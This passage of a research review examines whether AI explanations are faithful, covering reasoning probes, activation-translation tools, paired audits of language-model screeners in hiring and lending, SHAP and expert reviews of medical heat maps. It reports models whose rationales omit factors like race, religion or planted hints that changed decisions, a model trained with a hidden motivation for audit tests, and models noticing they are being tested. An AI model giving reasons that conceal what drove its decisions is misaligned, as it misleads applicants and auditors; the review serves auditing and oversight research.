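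The two groups also disagree about steering. Zhang and colleagues could shift δ by editing activations, but this did not reliably change the model's answer. They call this test a small pilot, and it used a different model and different tasks from those of Cox and colleagues. The disagreement may only mean that editing along a direction that predicts an answer changes that answer less reliably in some models than in others. Zhang and colleagues decline to conclude that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

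### Detecting a hint that the rationale leaves out

A probe can also detect a particular influence on the answer. In their experiments with planted hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option, using only cases in which the reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, the probes reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint.

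The harder problem is to tell, after the model has chosen the hinted option, whether it did so because of the hint or would have chosen it anyway. Here, a probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that was given the prompt, the full reasoning and a description of the hint. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though the margin was smaller for Llama than for Qwen and Gemma. A stronger language model might have narrowed the gap.

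Another probe identified which option the hint favoured. For Qwen, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, it was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning and 95% accurate at the end, but in the middle its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the probe could also recover the hint when the model had not followed it, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't prove that the model used it.

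To build a similar detector for employment gaps, an employer would need many applications scored with and without the gap. The employer could already calculate the average penalty from those scores. The detector would help by flagging later applications without scoring each one twice, if it worked outside the conditions in which the employer trained it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether their probes would work beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints.

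### What this means for a screener

None of these experiments used job applications, loan files, essays or medical images. The social-norms questions are probably the closest to grading a cover letter, since both require judgement and little calculation. On those questions, the models' answers were almost completely predictable before the models began to reason.

A language model needs written reasoning only for steps it can't complete internally, and it probably doesn't need it to recognize that fourteen months is less than three years. A rationale written before the grade is therefore least likely to have determined the grade when the model could reach it without written reasoning.

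A probe could reach a near-perfect AUC on a screener just because most applications are clear passes or clear failures. The rationale matters most to applicants close to the cut-off of 70, so an employer should test the probe separately on scores of, say, 65 to 75. The employer should also grade the same applicants without a rationale and count how many decisions change, which requires no access to activations.

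The exact figures from small models don't carry over to current ones. Training a model to reason at length may make its answers depend more on the text, as the results for GPT-OSS 20B suggest. But stronger models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A current model can probably grade more applications without written reasoning than the models that Cox and colleagues tested, but it may still use the reasoning it does write.

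An early leaning can also be overturned. Scalena and colleagues found many solutions in which the model was confident of one answer and later changed it. These solutions averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. In a smaller example, from *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, recommended driving in 10, and gave no recommendation in 6. Nine of the ten correct answers came when it reasoned at length.

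Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 22 of these runs. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of the 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 usable readings from unrelated prompts. The 15 included five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. Six runs is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the model leaning towards walking and occasionally correcting itself.

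The evidence that the model leaned toward "walk" before any reasoning is weaker than Jo's title implies. At the start of the response, the oracle gave "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended in that answer, and the difference from the unrelated prompts could easily be chance. The later readings often came after the model had written a good deal.

Reasons written after the grade is settled can still be accurate. A doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and then point to the band of blisters on one side of the body, which may be what prompted the diagnosis. Settling the grade early is therefore evidence against a rationale's causal faithfulness (whether writing it helped produce the grade), but it doesn't determine the rationale's explanatory faithfulness (whether it correctly states what the grade was based on).

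### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools turn activations into sentences. By the definition used for SHAP, these sentences are post-hoc explanations, since a separate procedure produces them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second receives one of its activations and writes a description. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation:

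*h* → text → *ĥ*

Training adjusts the second and third copies to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. If the description leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

This gives the tool an advantage over the retinopathy note-writer, which had only the photograph, the grade and the five probabilities. Two screeners that both score an applicant at 40 may have different activations, so their descriptions can differ too. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions. A false detail can survive if it does little harm to the reconstruction. In principle, the two copies could also develop a code, as the selector and grader did with the hyphen.

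In one of Anthropic's examples, the tool's output attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so using it on long texts takes a lot of computation.

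Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other tools for studying activations. Because the researchers had planted the motivation, this improvement is evidence that the tool's descriptions contain information about the model, although auditors using it still failed in most attempts.

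Other tools have similar weaknesses. Jo first tested whether the oracle could identify an answer already in the text, by giving it activations that included the start of the recommendation. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". An auditor who asked only the first question might have concluded that the activations contained no answer.

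The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, lists words for the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations with poor results and filters out words judged to be spurious. In their preliminary tests, it identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. For a screener, though, a filter would have to keep words such as "floor-buffing", which may look spurious because the criterion is absurd.

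Lindsey argues that because written reasoning may become less informative, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. Translations of activations can be wrong, so an employer should check what they suggest before relying on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer it from context. If a description of a screener's activations mentioned that an applicant was a woman, an auditor would learn that the model had probably inferred her gender. To find out whether that inference affected her score, the auditor would have to change the details that indicate her gender and run the screener again.

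## Paired-application audits in hiring, lending and admissions

In a paired-application audit, the auditor changes one detail of an application, runs the screener on both versions, and repeats this for many applicants. The method is older than automated screening. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. When the screener is a language model, an auditor can test thousands of pairs and check whether the model's written reasons mention the changed detail.

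### McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor prepares two versions of 1,000 payroll applications, one with an eighteen-month gap in employment and one with the gap filled. The screener makes these decisions:

| | Passes with the gap | Fails with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without the gap** | 280 | 50 |
| **Fails without the gap** | 20 | 650 |

The pass rate is 33% without the gap and 30% with it. In 930 pairs both versions got the same decision, so those pairs give no sign that the gap matters. McNemar's test uses only the other 70, the discordant pairs. If the gap had no effect, random variation would push these pairs in either direction equally often, about 35 each way. Let *b* be the number of applicants who pass only without the gap and *c* the number who pass only with it:

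χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|50 − 20| − 1)² / 70 ≈ 12.0

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value this large about one time in 2,000. If the auditor had compared 1,000 applicants with gaps to 1,000 other applicants without them, chance would produce a difference of three points or more about one time in seven. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between applicants.

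The net effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or three percentage points. Some of the 50 applicants who failed only with the gap might have got different decisions on two runs of the same version. The audit is therefore good evidence that gaps lower the pass rate, but it does not identify which applicants failed because of a gap. To find out whether the gap affected a single applicant's chances, the employer would have to run both versions of that application many times.

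### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an audit's result can depend on how realistic its prompt is. They had language models decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short prompts, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in all four open-weight models.

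The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to reason first removed those gaps, but adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

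Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the justifications from the biased conditions. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11% more often. The decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge that signal for any of them. Zero in 63 is compatible with a true acknowledgment rate of up to about 5%, which is still far below the rates at which reasoning models acknowledged planted hints.

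Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers added a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

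Better evidence came from editing the models' activations. Using a separate set of synthetic texts, Karvonen and Marks found the direction *u* in which average activations differed between Black and White candidates, and the midpoint *m* between the two groups along it. They then changed every activation *v* as the model processed a résumé:

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *m*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along the direction. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers did the same for gender. Gaps usually fell below one point and always fell below 2.5 points. The edit also shrank the college gap, although the researchers had built the edit without information about colleges. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions.

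The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. The edit requires access to a model's activations, which an employer using a commercial model through an online service normally doesn't have.

### Searching for factors that the reasons leave out

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of factors to test. Their software sorts the applications for a task into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without access to the screener's decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased evaluator. Another model rewrites applications so that each factor is present in one version and absent or reversed in the other.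 A further check discards factors whose rewrites change too much else in the application. The screener then writes its reasoning and a decision for each version.

The software reports a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if McNemar's test gives a significant result after a correction for the number of factors tested, and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs. A factor counts as cited only if the reasoning uses it as a justification, not if it merely repeats a fact from the application. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

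The audit covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3, 12B and 27B. The data were 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives the difference in acceptance rates for the factors that met both conditions.

| Factor | Task | Models affected | Effect in points | Version favoured |
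|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 | Female |
| Gender | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 | Female |
| Gender | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 | Female |
| Race or ethnicity | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 | Black |
| Race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 | Minority |
| Race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 | Minority |
| Religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 | Minority religion |
| English proficiency | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 | Flawless English |
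| Tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 | Formal |
| Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 | Fluent in Spanish |

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination against women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their 95% confidence intervals include zero in 17 of 52 cases, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because their formula for the intervals is meant for independent samples, so it ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

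In one published example, two loan applications from Miguel Garcia differed only in a sentence about his religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when rejecting him, but decided that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when approving him. It did not mention religion as a factor in either case.

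Overall, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 decisions over 2,500 applications. If all 2,500 pairs entered the test, the reported *p*-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ implies that the decision changed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many of these decisions might also have changed between two runs of the same application, so Garcia's pair is weak evidence about what decided his own case. The evidence that religion mattered is the net difference of about 93. The model did cite religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

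In another pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 sought a loan to buy a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. A loan officer who read only the rejection would probably find it sensible, since the income is odd for that job, and would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two versions. Even with both versions, the officer could not tell whether the suspicion about income led to the rejection or the model was going to reject him anyway.

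### A model that mentions demographics, and the audit's own limits

Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely race or gender. On one race-related factor, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The software reported 30 factors for the other six models but only three of them for Grok. It left out 10 of the other 27 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not significant.

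In loan decisions, Grok sometimes described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The software tended to count such remarks as citing the factor, so it could pass a model whose decisions still depended on race. To find out whether race matters, an employer therefore needs the test on the decisions, regardless of the stated reasons.

To validate the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise applicants on 20 factors, in both directions. The model had to hide the bias in half of the 80 cases and state it in the other half. The method was right in 92.5% of cases. It found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because it misclassified the factor as cited in the reasoning. But under the hidden instructions, the model always had to approve one group and reject the other. A bias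 that strong is much easier to find than a shift of three points. The researchers calculate that their usual sample sizes could reliably detect only effects of about four to five points.

They acknowledge that some rewrites may change more than the intended factor, although their check removed 42% of the proposed factors. One of their examples of tone seems to have this fault. In the casual version, the applicant wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while in the formal version the holiday would let the applicant's family recharge. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, perhaps because of the wording or perhaps because the loan would benefit a family.

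Some of the factors may be legitimate. An employer can have good reasons to value clear English, and models often mentioned it in their reasoning. In hiring, flawless English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the software did not report the effect because the model's reasoning cited language in 79% of responses. Fluency in Spanish is also a real skill, but a follow-up test suggests that the models did not simply favor any additional language. In the first 200 pairs for each of four models, adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. These estimates are rough, and none of the effects passed the full procedure.

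### Why audits disagree about the direction and size of bias

The models in those two studies are no longer current, and bias can change between generations. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, and McNemar's statistic is about 186. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, which limits the evidence for a reversal between generations.

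Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. This interval excludes effects as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found, at least for names in this setting. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and mostly turned reasoning off. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, so the newer result doesn't establish that these models would treat candidates equally if the prompt included a company description.

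The format of an audit can also hide a bias or make one appear. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank one résumé under four names, the models tied all four every time, as they did when only a hobby differed, so such a test cannot reveal a preference. When asked what the request was for, the models volunteered that it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. In rankings of résumés that varied in quality, candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was uncertain. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forcing models to choose between two résumés produced an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups, mainly because of format and position.

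Other setups show bias against women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) gave six small models candidate profiles explicitly labeled by gender or race and varied the wording of the job posting. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered recommendation scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for candidates who were not White. An audit that used only one posting could have missed both effects.

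The direction may also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. However, the versions also described men and women in different terms, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The rationales used warmer words for women, but these were largely adjectives the researchers had put in the résumés. Differences in tone between rationales are therefore poor evidence of bias unless the auditor has kept the tone of the applications the same.

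*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which using different cues for the same group changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias.

A name-swap audit also misses any disadvantage that comes from the rest of the application. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared outcomes for about 10,000 real applications with names removed. For each of nine language models, the lowest rate of high scores among racial groups was between 0.64 and 0.81 times the highest. The researchers' employer, Eightfold, sells a rival screening model, whose ratio was 0.957. These ratios compare different people, so they don't show how much of the gap came from qualifications and how much from proxies for race.

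*PopResume* (2026) tries to separate the direct effect of an applicant's group from its indirect effect through other features of the application. When Llama 3.1 8B screened accountants and auditors, the total group difference of 0.66 was the sum of a direct effect of −0.42 and an indirect effect of 1.08. A name swap is meant to measure the direct effect, which here has the opposite sign to the total. In the CV data that *LIBERTy* (2026) provides for testing explanations, gender affects the grade only through factors such as education and work experience. A screener that followed this pattern exactly would pass a name-swap audit even though its grades differed between men and women.

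### What SHAP would have shown

Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Arcuschin and colleagues computed feature attributions. SHAP could in principle have detected the effects of names and religion, but the values would depend on what replaced them. Suppose an applicant passes 34% of the time with a Black-sounding name and 30% of the time with either a White-sounding name or no name. If SHAP removes features by deleting them, and the name does not interact with the rest of the application, the Black-sounding name gets +4 points and the White-sounding name gets 0. If the applicant instead passes 34% of the time with no name, the values are 0 and −4. A paired audit would measure a four-point gap in both cases.

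SHAP can split one effect across several cues. If the screener adds four points when it detects that an applicant is a woman, and her name, title, pronouns and membership of a women's network each reveal this on their own, each cue is credited with one point. Four small bars on a chart are easy to overlook beside a large one for experience. An auditor can change all four cues together, but has to identify them first.

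Random variation also makes it hard to measure how one change affects a single applicant. If the applicant passes about half the time, getting the standard error down to one percentage point takes about 5,000 runs of each version of the application. A paired audit avoids running each application that many times by averaging over many applicants. An auditor could average SHAP values in the same way and compare groups, but each value requires many runs of the screener.

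The closest comparison of attributions and paired tests is in Barach (2026), *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. Barach trained a logistic regression, a simple scoring formula, on census records to stand in for a hiring system. Rescoring each person with sex, race and age group changed to the favoured values changed 8% of decisions. Barach then tried to identify those decisions from the protected features' share of the total attribution. The AUROC was 0.265, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using the size of the change in score instead gave an AUROC of 0.963.

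The poor result counts less against SHAP than it appears to, because it came from turning the attributions into a share, which ignores how close the person was to the cut-off. In an additive model, the SHAP values of the protected features, with the favoured group as the background, add up to exactly the change that the paired test measures. The 0.963 also partly results from the test's design, because the same rescoring defined which decisions counted as changed. In Barach's worked example, rescoring raised a rejected woman's score from 28.1 to 66.3. The itemised explanation attributed only 21.5 points to her sex, age and race, because it came from a linear approximation of the scorer.

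Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied name swaps in a search model that ranks profiles. The model scores each query word by its best match in the profile, then adds up the scores. Changing "Jasmine" to "Neha" in one profile lowered its total for "Who is an experienced doctor?" by 0.25. The score for "who" fell slightly, while the score for "doctor" rose. Over 55,440 swaps, the scores for function words such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as those for content words. This breakdown shows which query words' scores changed, but unlike SHAP it does not attribute the change to the input that caused it. Changing numbers or inserting invented words produced similar patterns, so the pattern is not a sign of name bias in particular.

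Attributions may be more useful for suggesting what to audit. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) trained models to guess an applicant's gender from letters without explicit gender terms, then used SHAP to find the words the models relied on. Although the SHAP values explain the gender classifier rather than an admissions screener, an auditor could change those words and check whether the screener's decisions change. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) used Integrated Gradients to find gendered words in a biased résumé scorer, masked them and retrained it, which reduced the gap between men's and women's scores. An attribution that shows no reliance on sensitive words is weaker evidence, because developers can train a model to hide its use of them, as *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) notes.

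No published study appears to have run both SHAP and a paired audit on the same language-model screener and compared the results with the screener's written reasons. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) comes fairly close. It applies fairness tests and token attribution to language models that decide loans. In its US data, the attributions pointed most often to the loan's identification number, which an auditor working from a list of protected characteristics would not have thought to change.

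## Studies with human experts and reviewers

Some studies ask experts, such as doctors, whether an explanation matches their own reading of a case. Others measure whether experts make better decisions when they see the explanation. The results can differ, because a doctor may fully agree with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

### Heat maps and the location of disease

In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist rate heat maps for scans of the breast, lungs and knee in a blinded review, with 50 maps per body part for each of two models. Each scan is a stack of images, called slices, and a tumour or torn cartilage appears on only some of them. One model was a standard network that processes the whole stack at once. Its maps were made with Grad-CAM, which highlights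 the regions that most affected the output. Only 37 of its 150 maps highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed accurately to the lesion's core.

The researchers had developed the other model themselves. It processes each slice separately and then combines the results. Its maps come from attention weights, which control how much each slice, and each patch within a slice, contributes to the output. The table compares the maps with how well each model detected disease.

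| Scan | Model | AUC | Maps on the right slice | Maps on the lesion's core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Standard network | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Lungs | Standard network | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee | Standard network | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Breast | New model | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lungs | New model | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee | New model | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

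Müller-Franzes and colleagues conclude that their model is easier to explain. But the two sets of maps came from different models and different mapping methods, so either difference could account for the improvement. The standard network was poor at detecting knee injuries, so maps that missed every tear may have correctly shown that it was responding to something else. That explanation is less convincing for the breast scans, where the network detected cancer well but no map pointed to the core of a tumour. The network may have used the tissue around the tumour, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse to locate it, and the radiologist's ratings don't show which.

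A more recent study found much higher agreement. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PulmoX-Net*, trained a network to sort chest X-rays into nine categories and had clinicians review 100 Grad-CAM maps. In 95 of them, the highlighted area at least partly matched the expected abnormality. The average rating for clinical plausibility was 4.39 out of 5.

Much of the contrast comes from the two studies' different standards. Wu and colleagues counted a partial match as a success, whereas the radiologist in the earlier study was looking for the core of the lesion. Several of the nine categories, such as changes to the chest wall, can also cover a large area, which makes a match easier. The clinicians reviewed only images that the network had classified correctly. It misclassified about 11% of its test images, and doctors most need the map to reveal a problem in those cases.

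The clinicians also noted that nine of the 100 maps highlighted artefacts, which are image features unrelated to the patient's body. Since 95 maps matched the abnormality, at least four of those must also have highlighted an artefact. A network can therefore produce a partial match while relying partly on something irrelevant.

Reviewers can also be more lenient than a measurement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 images. The maps scored 0.91 on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls inside the outline, so about 80 maps failed. Yet the paper reports only three to five cases in which the map missed a lesion or did not highlight it sufficiently. A reviewer may reasonably accept a map that covers a lesion even if its highest point is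 elsewhere, but that reviewer isn't checking what mattered most to the network.

### When a faithful map disagrees with the doctor

A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, and a heat map is supposed to show what the model responded to. The two should match only if the model uses the disease to make its prediction. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that models that detected COVID-19 from X-rays relied on shortcuts. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these included the markers that label the left or right side of the body, annotations on the image and the image's borders.

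If a model relies on a letter in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight that letter. A radiologist looking for signs of COVID-19 in the lungs would mark the map as wrong, even though the map would give the hospital a good reason not to use the model. A tool that highlighted the lungs in every picture would get a better rating and hide the problem. Agreement with experts therefore measures how plausible an explanation looks to them.

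Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, trained models to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays of people applying to enter the United States. They published heat maps for five images that a model had correctly flagged as abnormal and five that it had flagged by mistake. Two mapping methods generally highlighted similar regions. In the mistaken cases, a radiologist can't compare the highlighted region with an abnormality, because there is none, but would still want to know which part of a normal X-ray led the model to flag it.

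High agreement can still be useful evidence. If the maps repeatedly highlight small lesions in different places, the network is probably responding to those lesions, because the mapping method has no other information about where they are. Clark and colleagues found that attributions tend to follow conspicuous features, so the evidence is weaker when lesions stand out from their surroundings.

Agreement measured at one hospital may not hold at another. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that grades surgeons' skill and explains the grades. The study compared two groups of surgeons who operated on prostates of different sizes. At the hospital where the researchers trained the system, the reliability of its explanations of needle handling was about 0.54 for the first group and 0.47 for the second. At another hospital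 it was 0.63 for both groups, and at a third it was lower for the first group (0.58) than for the second (0.63). An average over all surgeons would hide these differences from a surgeon deciding whether to trust the feedback.

### Reports that fit the wrong grade

Experts often prefer a written explanation to a heat map. In *XDR-LVLM*, Ito, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) built a vision-language model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and writes a report with each grade. Three ophthalmologists and two medical residents compared the reports for 100 photographs with heat maps, rating both on scales from 0% to 100%. The reports averaged 88.7% for accuracy of explanation and 82.9% for clinical usefulness, compared with 68.5% and 55.2% for the heat maps.

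A report counted as accurate only if its findings and their link to the diagnosis were medically sound and consistent with the photograph. A doctor can judge that without knowing how the model chose the grade. The comparison also favoured the reports, because raters had to infer a reason from the heat maps.

When the model chose the wrong grade, its report often described features consistent with that grade. Ito and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think the report shows why the model made the mistake. It may, but they trained the model on diagnoses paired with supporting explanations, so it would tend to write a supporting explanation for any grade, whatever caused the error. They don't report how many such cases there were. The model identified only 68.9% of severe cases, so the problem could affect many of the patients who most need treatment.

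A doctor may be able to catch an error in one of these reports by checking the photograph for the lesions it mentions. If the report describes new blood vessels and the photograph shows none, the report is clearly wrong. But this check could miss the error if the report calls a severe case moderate based on a few real haemorrhages and leaves out the signs of more serious damage, because every lesion it mentions could be present.

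### Essay graders and their reasons

In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven language models grade 30 emails by American students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. They compared each model's reasons with those of a certified human rater using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. The rater also prepared the models' instructions, which included some examples the rater had graded.

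Their discussion states that the reasons were consistently more similar when the model and the rater gave the same score. The published averages show the opposite for six of the seven models:

| Model | Agreement with the rater's scores (weighted kappa) | Similarity of reasons, same score | Similarity of reasons, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
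| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Most of these averages come from 10 to 19 emails, so the small differences may be due to chance. GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores, but its reasons were less similar to the rater's than those of o1, which agreed much less well on scores. The averages therefore don't support the idea that a model that matches a teacher's scores also matches the teacher's reasons.

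The similarity measure may be part of the problem. "The vocabulary is varied and accurate" and "the vocabulary is limited and inaccurate" would lead to different scores, and a teacher would see at once that they disagree. But the two sentences share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close.

### Legal experts and extracted evidence

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) combined expert judgement with deletion tests. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a rights violation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 out of 1. They then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract passages from each case as explanations of the prediction. MaRC searches for a compact selection of text that is enough to produce the prediction and whose removal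 weakens it. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages that affect the prediction most.

For ten cases, a legal expert read only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's passages did neither in nine cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates and paragraph numbers. Another expert, who knew the Court had found a violation, had chosen evidence from the same cases, mostly whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which preserved the order of events.

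MaRC nevertheless did best on the deletion tests. Its passages scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (higher is better), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random passages. This could mean that the passages accurately showed what the classifier relied on, but that this was a poor basis for its decisions. A classifier can learn to use dates and paragraph numbers if they are associated with the outcome in its training data, and a lawyer would be right to find such reasons unconvincing.

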